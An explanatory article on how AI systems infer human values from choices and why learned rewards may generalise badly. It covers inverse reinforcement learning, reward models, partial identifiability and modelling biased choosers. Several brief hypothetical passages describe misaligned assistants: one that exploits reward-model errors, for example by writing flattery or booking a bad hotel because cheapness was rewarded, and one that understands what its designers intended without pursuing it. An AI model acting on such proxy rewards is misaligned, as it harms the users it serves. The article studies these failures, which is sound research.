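# Generalising learned human values beyond the training distribution

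## What value learning is and why it must go beyond its data

Value learning is artificial intelligence research on building machines that use evidence such as choices, ratings and statements to infer what a person or group wants, and then act on what they infer. The evidence comes from a limited range of situations, but most useful systems will also have to act outside that range. To do so, they must extend the values they have learned to new situations, which is called value generalisation.

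Researchers want machines to learn values because goals written by hand tend to leave things out. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable machine with the goal of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal excludes stealing resources or kidnapping people to test treatments on. Adding prohibitions one at a time does not help much, because the programmer has to think of every harmful method before the machine finds it. Soares compares this to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats, but programmers can train a recogniser on labelled examples, and value learning tries the same approach.

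Researchers in this field are often vague about what a value is. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define the term and use preferences as a stand-in. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) explicitly defines a value as a psychological fact about a person, consisting of an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. Because this judgment can be hypothetical, people can value things they have never thought about.

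Suppose Ana has used a digital assistant for a year. It has a record of what she bought and returned, which invitations she accepted, how she travelled to work, and which of its suggestions she rated well. It now orders her groceries and drafts her messages. She is thinking of letting it plan her holidays, and perhaps later manage her savings.

### Reward functions and how machines learn them

A reward function is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how good it is. Ana's might give 2 to a quiet evening at home and 0.5 to a work dinner. A machine with a reward function looks for the actions that lead to the highest expected total reward over time.

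In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function, and the machine finds by trial and error some behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts with behaviour that is already optimal and recovers the reward function behind it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. They assume that the person acts to maximise expected total reward under some unknown function, then search for a function under which the best behaviour matches what the person did.

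If Ana regularly skips a crowded express and waits for the slow train, a function that rewards sitting down would explain her choice. If the slow train is also cheaper, so would a function that rewards low fares. This kind of ambiguity is very hard to remove.

The standard argument for learning a reward function instead of copying what Ana does, given in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that a reward function is compact and carries over to states the demonstrations did not include. If Ana moves to another city, a copy of her old route is useless, but a reward for sitting down still ranks the new city's trains. So from early on, part of the case for learning rewards was the hope that they would generalise.

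People do not always choose their best option, and most current methods account for this by modelling choice as noisy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they choose the best option more often. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this overestimates how rational people are, because human errors are often systematic. For example, people react to how a question is worded and weigh losses more heavily than gains. A method that treats such errors as random noise will learn some of them as values.

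For language models the usual tool is a reward model, a trained network that predicts which outputs people would prefer and scores them accordingly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally they train the language model to produce answers that score well. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers:

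P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the assistant drafts two replies to a friend of Ana's, and the reward model gives the warm one 1.8 and the formal one 0.8. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.368, and 1 / 1.368 is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that Ana will choose the warm reply 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 would give 95 in 100, and a difference of zero an even chance. (With two options and β set to 1, Boltzmann rationality reduces to the same formula.)

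The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.8 and 100.8 would give the same 73 per cent, so the scores have no natural zero, and a high score does not mean that a reply is good in any absolute sense. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the reply the person chose. If Ana picks the warm reply the penalty is 0.31, and if she picks the formal one it is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to make the average penalty small over all the comparisons in the data.

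Once trained, the network returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything in those comparisons. The penalty does not directly check the scores for such text.

### In and out of distribution

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples came from, and how often each occurs. A situation unlike those is out of distribution. For example, a spam filter trained on an accountant's mail may learn to discard messages full of drug names and dosages, because nearly all such messages in that mail are junk. If a hospital pharmacist uses the same filter, it will discard her work email, because it applies the same rule to a different kind of mail.

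Ordinary testing can miss this sort of failure. Soares retells an old machine learning parable about a classifier for spotting tanks among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the ones without tanks on a sunny day, so the classifier learned to measure brightness. It did very well on photographs that its makers had held back for testing, because those came from the same two days, but badly on new ones.

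The story is a parable, but Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured something similar in reward models. They trained a larger "student" model on preference labels from a smaller "teacher", then tested both models on held-out comparisons from the same dataset (in distribution) and on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness (out of distribution). In one case, a student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset beat its teacher by 0.33 points of accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons. It was 4.69 points ahead on a second helpfulness dataset and 2.61 points behind on a third. Neither result could have been predicted from the HelpSteer3 score, even though the student was trained with the paper's proposed remedy, which keeps a student's internal representations close to what they were before training. In all three datasets, someone judged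 which of two answers was more helpful, so the shift between them was small compared with the shifts that worry people about value learning.

A system's own training can also move it out of distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the comparisons come from one distribution of responses, and training against the reward model then produces another. The improved system may find styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons, and the reward model has to extrapolate to them. If Ana had rated a few hundred plain messages, an assistant that searches for the highest-scoring message could write flattery of a kind she has never rated, even though Ana hasn't changed.

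### The value generalisation problem

De Font-Reaulx describes the general difficulty in terms of sets. Let V be all the values a person has, and let S be the subset of V that the person manages to communicate, by behaviour or otherwise. The machine forms its own representation, V′. Even if V′ agrees with V everywhere on S, it may differ from V on any outcome outside S.

His example is that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it, say by running away from one. Ana's record doesn't show whether she has this preference either. Her whole year of choices can fit both a version of V′ that ranks a bedroom without scorpions far above a bedroom with one and a version that is indifferent between the two.

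This problem is separate from that of interpreting observed choices. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf and may want anchovies or may have mistaken the can for tuna. Even if a machine interpreted all of Ben's choices correctly, it would still have no observation of his attitude to a new technology or to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Statistics can help predict some values that the training data doesn't cover. Spotify, for example, uses correlations across a large population of listeners to predict fairly well whether someone will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this would work for everything people care about. Many situations are too personal for the population to offer good precedents. Knowing that high earners tend to prefer opera to country music does little to help predict whether Ana would want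 her father to move in with her. Outcomes that have never occurred have no precedents at all. Prediction would be much easier if people valued things strictly in proportion to pleasure and pain, which is part of the appeal of giving machines a simpler objective such as welfare. De Font-Reaulx instead proposes inferring unseen values from known ones.

He also argues that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because a system needs an accurate picture of every outcome it can influence. A system that only picks the next song needs to know about songs, but one with superhuman abilities would also need to be right about far-fetched catastrophes, where statistical methods have the least evidence to work from. This seems correct about what a system needs to know, but the gap may not always widen, since a more capable system may also be a better predictor. Mistakes can still become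 more serious, though. If Ana's assistant chooses the wrong brand of coffee, she can send it back, but she could need years to recover from a misjudgement about her savings.

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current systems predict a person's unstated preferences, using real people in a situation similar to Ana's. Forty-two people kept logs of their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about preferences that the logs did not state outright. The researchers added synthetic events to the logs, about half the total, and gave them to 54 language models. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8 per cent, where random guessing would give 25. With the full log, they averaged 47.2 per cent, and the best model scored 55.0. When the researchers added a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of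 the person's survey answers, the best score rose to 73.2.

The gap between 73.2 and 100 may partly reflect people's own inconsistency. In a different study, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), participants faced some of the same dilemmas twice in one session, with the options in a new order, and made the same choice only 69.4 per cent of the time. The dilemmas were harder than questions about food and shopping, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that the ceiling for predicting someone's answers is below 100 per cent. The score of 55.0 from the log alone is more relevant to Ana's assistant, which would have no summary of her answers to questions she has not yet faced.

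### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

Value learning involves three easily confused tasks: inferring what people value from evidence, predicting what they would value in new cases, and making the system act on the prediction. Within the first task, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues distinguish identifying which values are relevant in a setting from estimating how much weight a particular person gives to each. For example, a system could learn that cost and comfort both matter to Ana when she commutes without learning how much she would pay for a seat.

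Acting on people's values is a separate problem from predicting them, because a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Soares illustrates this with evolution. People know that sex feels good because it led to reproduction, but they still use contraceptives, because understanding the process that shaped them gives them no motive to serve its "purpose". A machine could likewise work out exactly what its designers intended and have no tendency to do it, unless they had built it to. De Font-Reaulx sets the problem aside by assuming that the AI already has the goal of maximising V′. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* similarly separates defining the behaviour we want, even if the definition would take infinite computing power to apply, from getting a system to produce that behaviour. These are reasonable ways to divide the work, but a complete solution to the prediction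 problem would still leave the problem of getting a system to act on what it predicts.

There is some evidence that language models can recognise which action fits a value, yet make choices that only weakly match the values they report. Huang and colleagues took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible actions for each, with every action expressing one of ten basic values such as security or benevolence. When asked to pick the action that best fitted a named value, four models were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also gave ten models a standard questionnaire about which values matter to them, and compared the answers with the actions the models chose when no value was named. The correlation was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 human participants, so the mismatch is not unique to models. Some of it may come from the questionnaire, since rewording the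 instructions changed the models' questionnaire answers much more than their choices.

Asking a model to think more does not seem to close the gap between its stated values and its behaviour. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models state their values, reason explicitly and then write dialogue for 4,941 scenarios, and the dialogue still departed from the stated values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark similarly tests predicting a preference separately from judging when someone wants help, because an assistant can be right about the preference and still help at the wrong moment.

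If Ana's assistant books her a hotel next to a nightclub, any of the three tasks may have gone wrong. The assistant may have inferred from her year of early nights that she had few invitations, not that she likes quiet. It may have learned that she likes quiet but failed to apply this to hotels, which it had never booked for her before. Or it may have correctly predicted that she would hate the hotel and booked it anyway, because its training had rewarded cheap bookings. More data about Ana might well fix the first two faults, but probably not the third.

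## Why the same choices fit many different values

Ana always takes the slow train to work. It is cheap and runs along the coast, while the fast train costs more and runs through tunnels. Suppose her assistant explains the habit with two nonnegative weights, s for scenery and c for a low fare. The slow train scores s + c and the fast train scores 0, so the logistic formula gives a probability of σ(s + c) that she takes the slow train. Any weights that sum to 2 give the same probability, σ(2) or about 0.88, so the assistant can't tell from this habit whether Ana cares only about scenery, only about money, or about some mixture of the two.

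On holiday she has to choose between a scenic, expensive train and a cheap one through tunnels. The probability that she picks the scenic train is now σ(s − c), which is 0.88 if she cares only about scenery and 0.12 if she cares only about money. Weights that gave the same predictions for her commute give every probability between these two.

More mornings of the same kind don't narrow the range of predictions for the holiday. If Ana never takes the fast train, fitting the model pushes the sum of the weights up, because a larger sum makes her record more probable. With a sum of 4, the model predicts her commute with probability 0.98, and the range for the holiday widens to between 0.02 and 0.98.

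### What unlimited data leaves open

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, because a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch mention in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), a reward function assigns the same reward to everything, so all behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This picks out one function, but the observed behaviour is equally consistent with the others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also repeats an older objection to the method, that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so there is no reason to assume they are clearly better than the alternatives.

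In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. They treat a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The reward function is then only partially identifiable, meaning the data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates. This ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same result in use, such as the same best policy (a rule for what to do in each state).

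Some ambiguity about a person's rewards is harmless. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. If Φ is 5 on the station platform and 0 everywhere else, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), Ana gains 5 when she reaches the platform and loses 5 when she leaves it. Every complete journey therefore has the same total reward as before. Her choices between journeys can't reveal the bonus because they don't depend on it.

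A different kind of ambiguity causes trouble when the environment changes. Suppose Ana gets a seat on her train nine days in ten. One candidate function assigns a value of 1 whether she sits or stands. Another assigns 2 to sitting and −8 to standing, which also averages 1 (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8). Her decision to take that train depends only on the average, so the two functions predict the same behaviour while the odds stay the same. Then the railway shortens its trains, and she gets a seat one day in two. The average is still 1 under the first function, but −3 under the second.

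Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any true reward function, any old and new environment, and any set of numbers, some reward function fits the old environment perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the new one, wherever the effects of an action have changed. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as they do in the seat example. It covers learning from demonstrations, including those by people who choose noisily.

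Comparisons can reveal more about a person's values than choices do. For example, the assistant could ask Ana directly whether she would mind standing. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of experience would determine the whole reward function, except for events that cannot happen in the environment where the data came from. This is a large exception for value generalisation, because a new technology may make some of those events possible.

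Noise in Ana's choices helps an observer learn how much she prefers one option to another. If she always picked the better of two options, her choices would reveal only their order. If she errs more often when the options are close, her error rate also reveals how far apart they are. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, found a similar contrast for people who are still discovering what they like. When a learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero over time, an observer can identify that option by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last, but no method can in general recover how much better it is. When the learner settles into Boltzmann-rational choice, an observer can also recover the sizes of the differences by counting how often each option is chosen. In both cases, Ana's comparisons and the learner's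 choices, recovering the sizes requires knowing the exact form of the noise, which nobody knows for real people.

### A reward model can fit well and still choose badly

Training a reward model makes its average error small, but a system that optimises against the model picks whatever scores highest, even if the score is wrong. Suppose an assistant uses a reward model to choose travel plans, and one plan in a thousand in the training data has a connection too short to catch. The model overrates that plan by 10 points and scores the others correctly, so its average error is 0.01. If the bad plan is worth −5 to Ana and the best plan is worth 3, the model scores them at 5 and 3, and the assistant will book the bad one every time. Its regret, which is how much worse Ana does than she would with the best plan, is 8.

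More data of the same kind can fix this for plans that the data include. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a failure that remains even with infinite data. People often choose a situation for what it leads to, but a common training method treats the choice as a judgment of the situation itself. The paper's example has three states, which we can adapt to Ana's holidays. Ordinary life at home has a reward of 0 and lasts a long time, an airport queue has a reward of −1, and the beach after it has a large reward before she goes home. If the assistant asks whether she would rather be in the queue or at home, she picks the queue because the beach comes next.

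With unlimited comparisons of this kind, the learned reward for each state becomes the true value of being there, including everything that follows, plus a constant. This reward reproduces Ana's choice probabilities exactly, so training error is as low as it can be. But the policy that maximises it takes her to the airport and keeps her in the queue for ever, which is the worst available policy by her own values.

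Even a small confusion of means and ends can have this effect. Suppose the beach earns 100 and each stay at home lasts 100 steps. One round of home, queue and beach then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. Suppose also that the learned reward is right about home and the beach but gives the queue 5 instead of −1. Under this learned reward, a full round earns about 1.03 a step, while staying in the queue earns 5 a step. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about bad policies only for this small environment, but they expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an unpleasant stepping stone is easy to stay on.

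A reward model learned from comparisons can also be wrong about when to stop. Its scores have no natural zero, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a case where this matters. Suppose each step of a hotel search has a true reward of −1 for Ana, and the learned reward adds 2 to every step. The difference in total reward between two equally long stretches of search stays the same, so the model's predictions about her comparisons do not change. But each step now has a reward of 1, so an assistant following the learned reward should never finish, although under the true reward it should finish quickly.

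### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The results so far mostly take for granted that the observer knows how people's choices depend on their wants. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), dropped that assumption. They describe a person as two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns wants into behaviour, including skill, forgetfulness and bias. Feeding the reward function into the planner gives the person's policy π:

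p(R) = π

An observer who wants to help has to infer the pair (p, R) from π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows π perfectly. In Ana's case, this means knowing what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits π, because for any R there is a planner that outputs π whatever its input. If nothing limits which planners are possible, Ana's behaviour is as compatible with hating the coast as with loving it. A machine that acts on one of the compatible reward functions may have a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

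When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They construct three pairs that are very simple by this measure and fit Ana's behaviour perfectly, but describe her incorrectly.

| Reading of Ana | Her reward function | Her planner | What a machine serving that reward would do |
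| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and outputs π | Anything at all |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | Keep her doing what she does now |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Stop her doing what she does now |

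The three pairs in the table are simple because each can be built from the simplest pair that fits Ana, meaning the one with the shortest program. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. If those lines take at most c bits, each of the three is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair.

A similar trick works on the sensible pair, whatever it is. If we reverse the sign of Ana's reward function and change her planner so that it reverses the sign of any reward function it receives, the two reversals cancel and her behaviour stays the same. In this version, Ana wants the opposite of everything she really wants, but she errs so systematically that nobody can tell from her behaviour. This description is at most a few lines longer than the sensible one.

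### What the theorem proves and what it leaves to argument

Mindermann and Armstrong prove these steps for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. They need a condition like this because someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair.

They also believe that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest ones, but they offer only arguments for this and call it a conjecture. One argument is that a sensible account of Ana has to include the size of each of her errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to contain facts like these, which the three simple pairs lack. They also point out that judgments about what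 counts as an error vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people describe their own values differently when the questions come in a different order. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that separates wants from errors and have not found one.

I think these arguments are weaker than the theorem.

The proofs show that the sensible pair contains a lot of information, but the shortest program for Ana's behaviour may also be long, and it might happen to compute that behaviour from her actual wants and biases. Under the proofs, the sensible pair can be shorter than a rival by at most c bits. Even a small difference can matter, because a simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. A sensible pair 20 bits shorter than a rival would be about a million times as probable.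 The conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong pair therefore depends on the conjecture.

The sign-reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture, because whether "pick the highest" or "pick the lowest" gives the shorter program depends on the programming language, not on Ana.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. In the appendices to the preprint of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Mindermann and Armstrong add running time to the measure, and the indifferent pair still does well. So do the other two, if planners can read a reward function's code as well as its outputs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but other bad pairs could meet that requirement by splitting their complexity between planner and reward function.

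### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions about which behaviour expresses values and which is error. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

Economists make such an assumption when they treat what people choose as what they prefer. Another is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Either would exclude the anti-rational reading of Ana. Models of particular biases rest on more detailed assumptions of the same kind.

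The preprint's appendices also consider examining the internal process behind a person's decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These motives are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, her code could reveal which motive she has, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But anyone reading the code would still have to assume that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really stands for that, and human brains don't have named variables.

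A normative assumption narrows down the planner enough to settle what simplicity leaves open, but the assumption may be false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model of how human behaviour depends on preferences. For instance, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that they discount more steeply over short delays. So Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to faulty conclusions. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. These results give some reason to keep improving the models, though researchers in such experiments can check the inferred reward against a known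 one, which they can't do with real people.

### Observing people in several environments

Ana's holiday shows how a second environment can help. If she picks the scenic, expensive train 73 times in 100, then s − c = 1. Her commute already gave s + c = 2, so s is 1.5 and c is 0.5. The holiday choice separates scenery from price, which years of commuting could not do. A benchmark for language models relies on the same kind of separation.

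Cao and colleagues prove that different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in people who choose noisily over many steps. In an environment with 10 states and 3 possible actions in each, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The probabilities of the three actions in a state must sum to 1, so perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour gives only two independent numbers per state, or 20 in all. The other 10, one per state, are undetermined, and they reflect how much the person values being in each state because of what may follow. Observing the same person in a second environment can help determine them. If the effects of actions or the person's discount rate differ enough between the two environments, at most one reward function fits both, up to a constant. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring behaviour can become large errors in the reward.

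Three papers from 2026 support both parts of this result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* restates the limit for a single environment, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends it to much more general spaces of states and actions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* shows that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some ambiguity, and proposes an algorithm that selects the most informative environments and questions. In its analysis, comparisons constrain the reward function most when data are unlimited, while demonstrations give more information per query when queries are limited. A system may not need to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that a learned reward transfers, even if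 the reward is not fully known.

Varied environments separate wants that usually go together, but not wants from errors. If Ana had weights of −1.5 and −0.5 and tended to pick the worse option, she would make the same choices on both journeys. Mindermann and Armstrong stress that observing more situations cannot remove this ambiguity, because the policy in their theorem already covers every situation. Ana's beliefs can also mislead the assistant. If she takes the scenic train because she wrongly thinks it is faster, the assistant will overestimate how much she likes scenery. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its model of the world, and what this implies for predicting its actions when its environment changes.

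Nobody can observe Ana in circumstances that do not yet exist, so a system may have to act while several reward functions still fit her observed choices. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) states that most existing methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. It proposes keeping the whole set and choosing the action whose worst-case loss is smallest.

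Suppose the assistant must book Ana's holiday train knowing only that s + c = 2, where s is what the scenic train is worth to her and c is what the cheap one is worth. Booking either train could leave her 2 worse off than booking the other. Suppose there is also a third train that scores 0.6 for scenery and 0.6 for cheapness. It is worth 0.6s + 0.6c = 1.2 whatever the weights are, so the most she could lose by taking it is 0.8, and the assistant should book it. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. When it is too large, the system needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee. The method lets a system act sensibly without knowing Ana's weights, but its guarantee holds only if her true reward function is among the candidates, which again depends on the assumptions about how she chooses.

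### Priors that people share

People face the same ambiguity when they interpret one another, yet they often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation.

In de Font-Reaulx's example of Ben and the anchovies, a model that combines Ben's choice with prior information about his beliefs and values can infer whether he took the can by mistake. Suppose Ben would take the can half the time if he liked anchovies, and 2 per cent of the time, by mistake, if he didn't. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he likes them, that probability rises to 96 per cent when he takes the can. If the observer has good reason to think he hates them and starts at 1 per cent, it rises only to 20 per cent, and a mistake remains the better explanation.

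A machine might acquire priors like these from people, for instance by pretraining on their writing. This could help with both kinds of ambiguity, since people have expectations about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. But the differences between American and Indian participants suggest that people only partly share these priors, so a machine that learns them also learns a particular group's view of what is reasonable.

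A prior also has the most influence where the evidence is weakest. If most people who commute along the coast care more about the view than the fare, the assistant will book Ana the scenic train. But she may be an exception, and her years of commuting could not have corrected the guess.

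## Telling lasting desires from momentary wants

Ana's assistant also controls her television. Most evenings, when an episode of her series ends around eleven, she lets another one play, and most mornings she regrets it. If the assistant assumes that people choose what they want, which is one possible normative assumption, it will wrongly conclude that she likes staying up late. It needs a way to distinguish wants that Ana would stand by from impulses that will have passed by morning.

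### A preference that reverses

Suppose Ana values watching one more episode at 5 and the tiredness it causes the next day at −8, and she discounts each value by dividing it by one plus the delay in days. At eleven, the pleasure is immediate and counts for 5. The tiredness is a day away and counts for −8 / 2 = −4, so she watches.

If the assistant had asked her the evening before, the pleasure would have been one day away and the tiredness two. The pleasure would have counted for 5 / 2 = 2.5 and the tiredness for 8 / 3, or about 2.67, so she would have said no. The episode and the tiredness it causes are the same on both evenings. With these numbers, she changes her mind when the episode is 16 hours away.

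Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and the reversal depends on the shape of the discount curve. If each day of delay halved a value, Ana would compare 5 with 4 at eleven and 2.5 with 2 the evening before, so she would want to watch in both cases.

Now suppose her choices follow the logistic formula, so that at eleven she watches with probability σ(5 − 4), or about 73% of the time. A learner that assumes she is rational and weighs tomorrow as much as today will fit a single value, +1, to the episode and the tiredness together, so the assistant keeps playing episodes. Without discounting, the two together are worth 5 − 8 = −3.

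A learner that models the discounting has two unknowns, the pleasure b and the later harm c. From Ana's late-night choices, it can infer only that b − c/2 = 1. This fits b = 5 and c = 8, but it also fits b = 1 and c = 0, in which case the episode is a harmless treat. Modelling the bias therefore makes the learner less certain at first, and it needs choices made at a different delay to find b and c. When asked a day ahead, Ana says yes with probability σ(2.5 − 2.67), or about 46 times in 100, which gives b/2 − c/3 = −1/6. Only b = 5 and c = 8 satisfy both equations.

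The learner that assumes she is rational could observe the same two frequencies but would have to treat their difference as noise. With equal numbers of evening and day-ahead choices, its best estimate is about +0.38, so it would still play the episode.

This calculation assumes a known value for how steeply Ana discounts. If the learner had to estimate that value too, it would need choices at three or more delays.

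### Modelling biased and misinformed choosers

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that infers preferences, biases and false beliefs together from the routes simulated people take across a small grid of streets to find lunch. The model divides a value at delay d by 1 + kd, where k sets how steeply a person discounts (Ana's k is 1). Each restaurant has an immediate value and a delayed one, so a doughnut, like Ana's late episode, can be pleasant now and have bad effects later.

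Some of these people are naive, meaning they expect to keep their present ranking of the options. Others are sophisticated and foresee their own lapses. Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would go in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The learner starts with a wide range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and how erratically they behave. It then gives more weight to those who would probably have walked the observed route. From Alice's route it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set off towards it. But she can't value it much more, or she would have walked past the shop.

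Beth's detour has another possible explanation. Suppose a noodle shop along her route is closed. She may have set out for noodles without knowing this, and settled for the cafe when she found out. If the learner thinks she probably believed the shop was open, her route becomes evidence that she likes noodles, although she never ate any. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, examine a similar problem with people who give feedback to a robot. If these people misunderstand how the robot's actions work, a learner that ignores this can misread what they want from the robot.

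In another test, a simulated person ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. A learner that ignores time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The learner that Evans and colleagues built gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. They showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split.

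People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. A group of 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the cafe twice rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's route and Beth's. People who had seen no earlier choices and did not know whether the walker was well informed more often wrote about false beliefs or plain preferences. This seems sensible, since one odd route is weak evidence of a bias.

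The experiments compare the learner with human observers, so they show that it reasons roughly as people do about simple cases, but they can't show that either is right about what a real person wants. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for later work.

### When platforms read impulse as preference

Social media companies infer what users want from what they click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the companies to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

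In their model, a user has a thoughtful self and an impulsive self. The thoughtful self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. The impulsive self moves straight on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the thoughtful self has had enough. As long as the user opens the app at all, the expected results of a visit are:

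Benefit to the thoughtful self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Number of items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pull on impulse | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Some pull | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
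| Strong pull | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
| No pull, but interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

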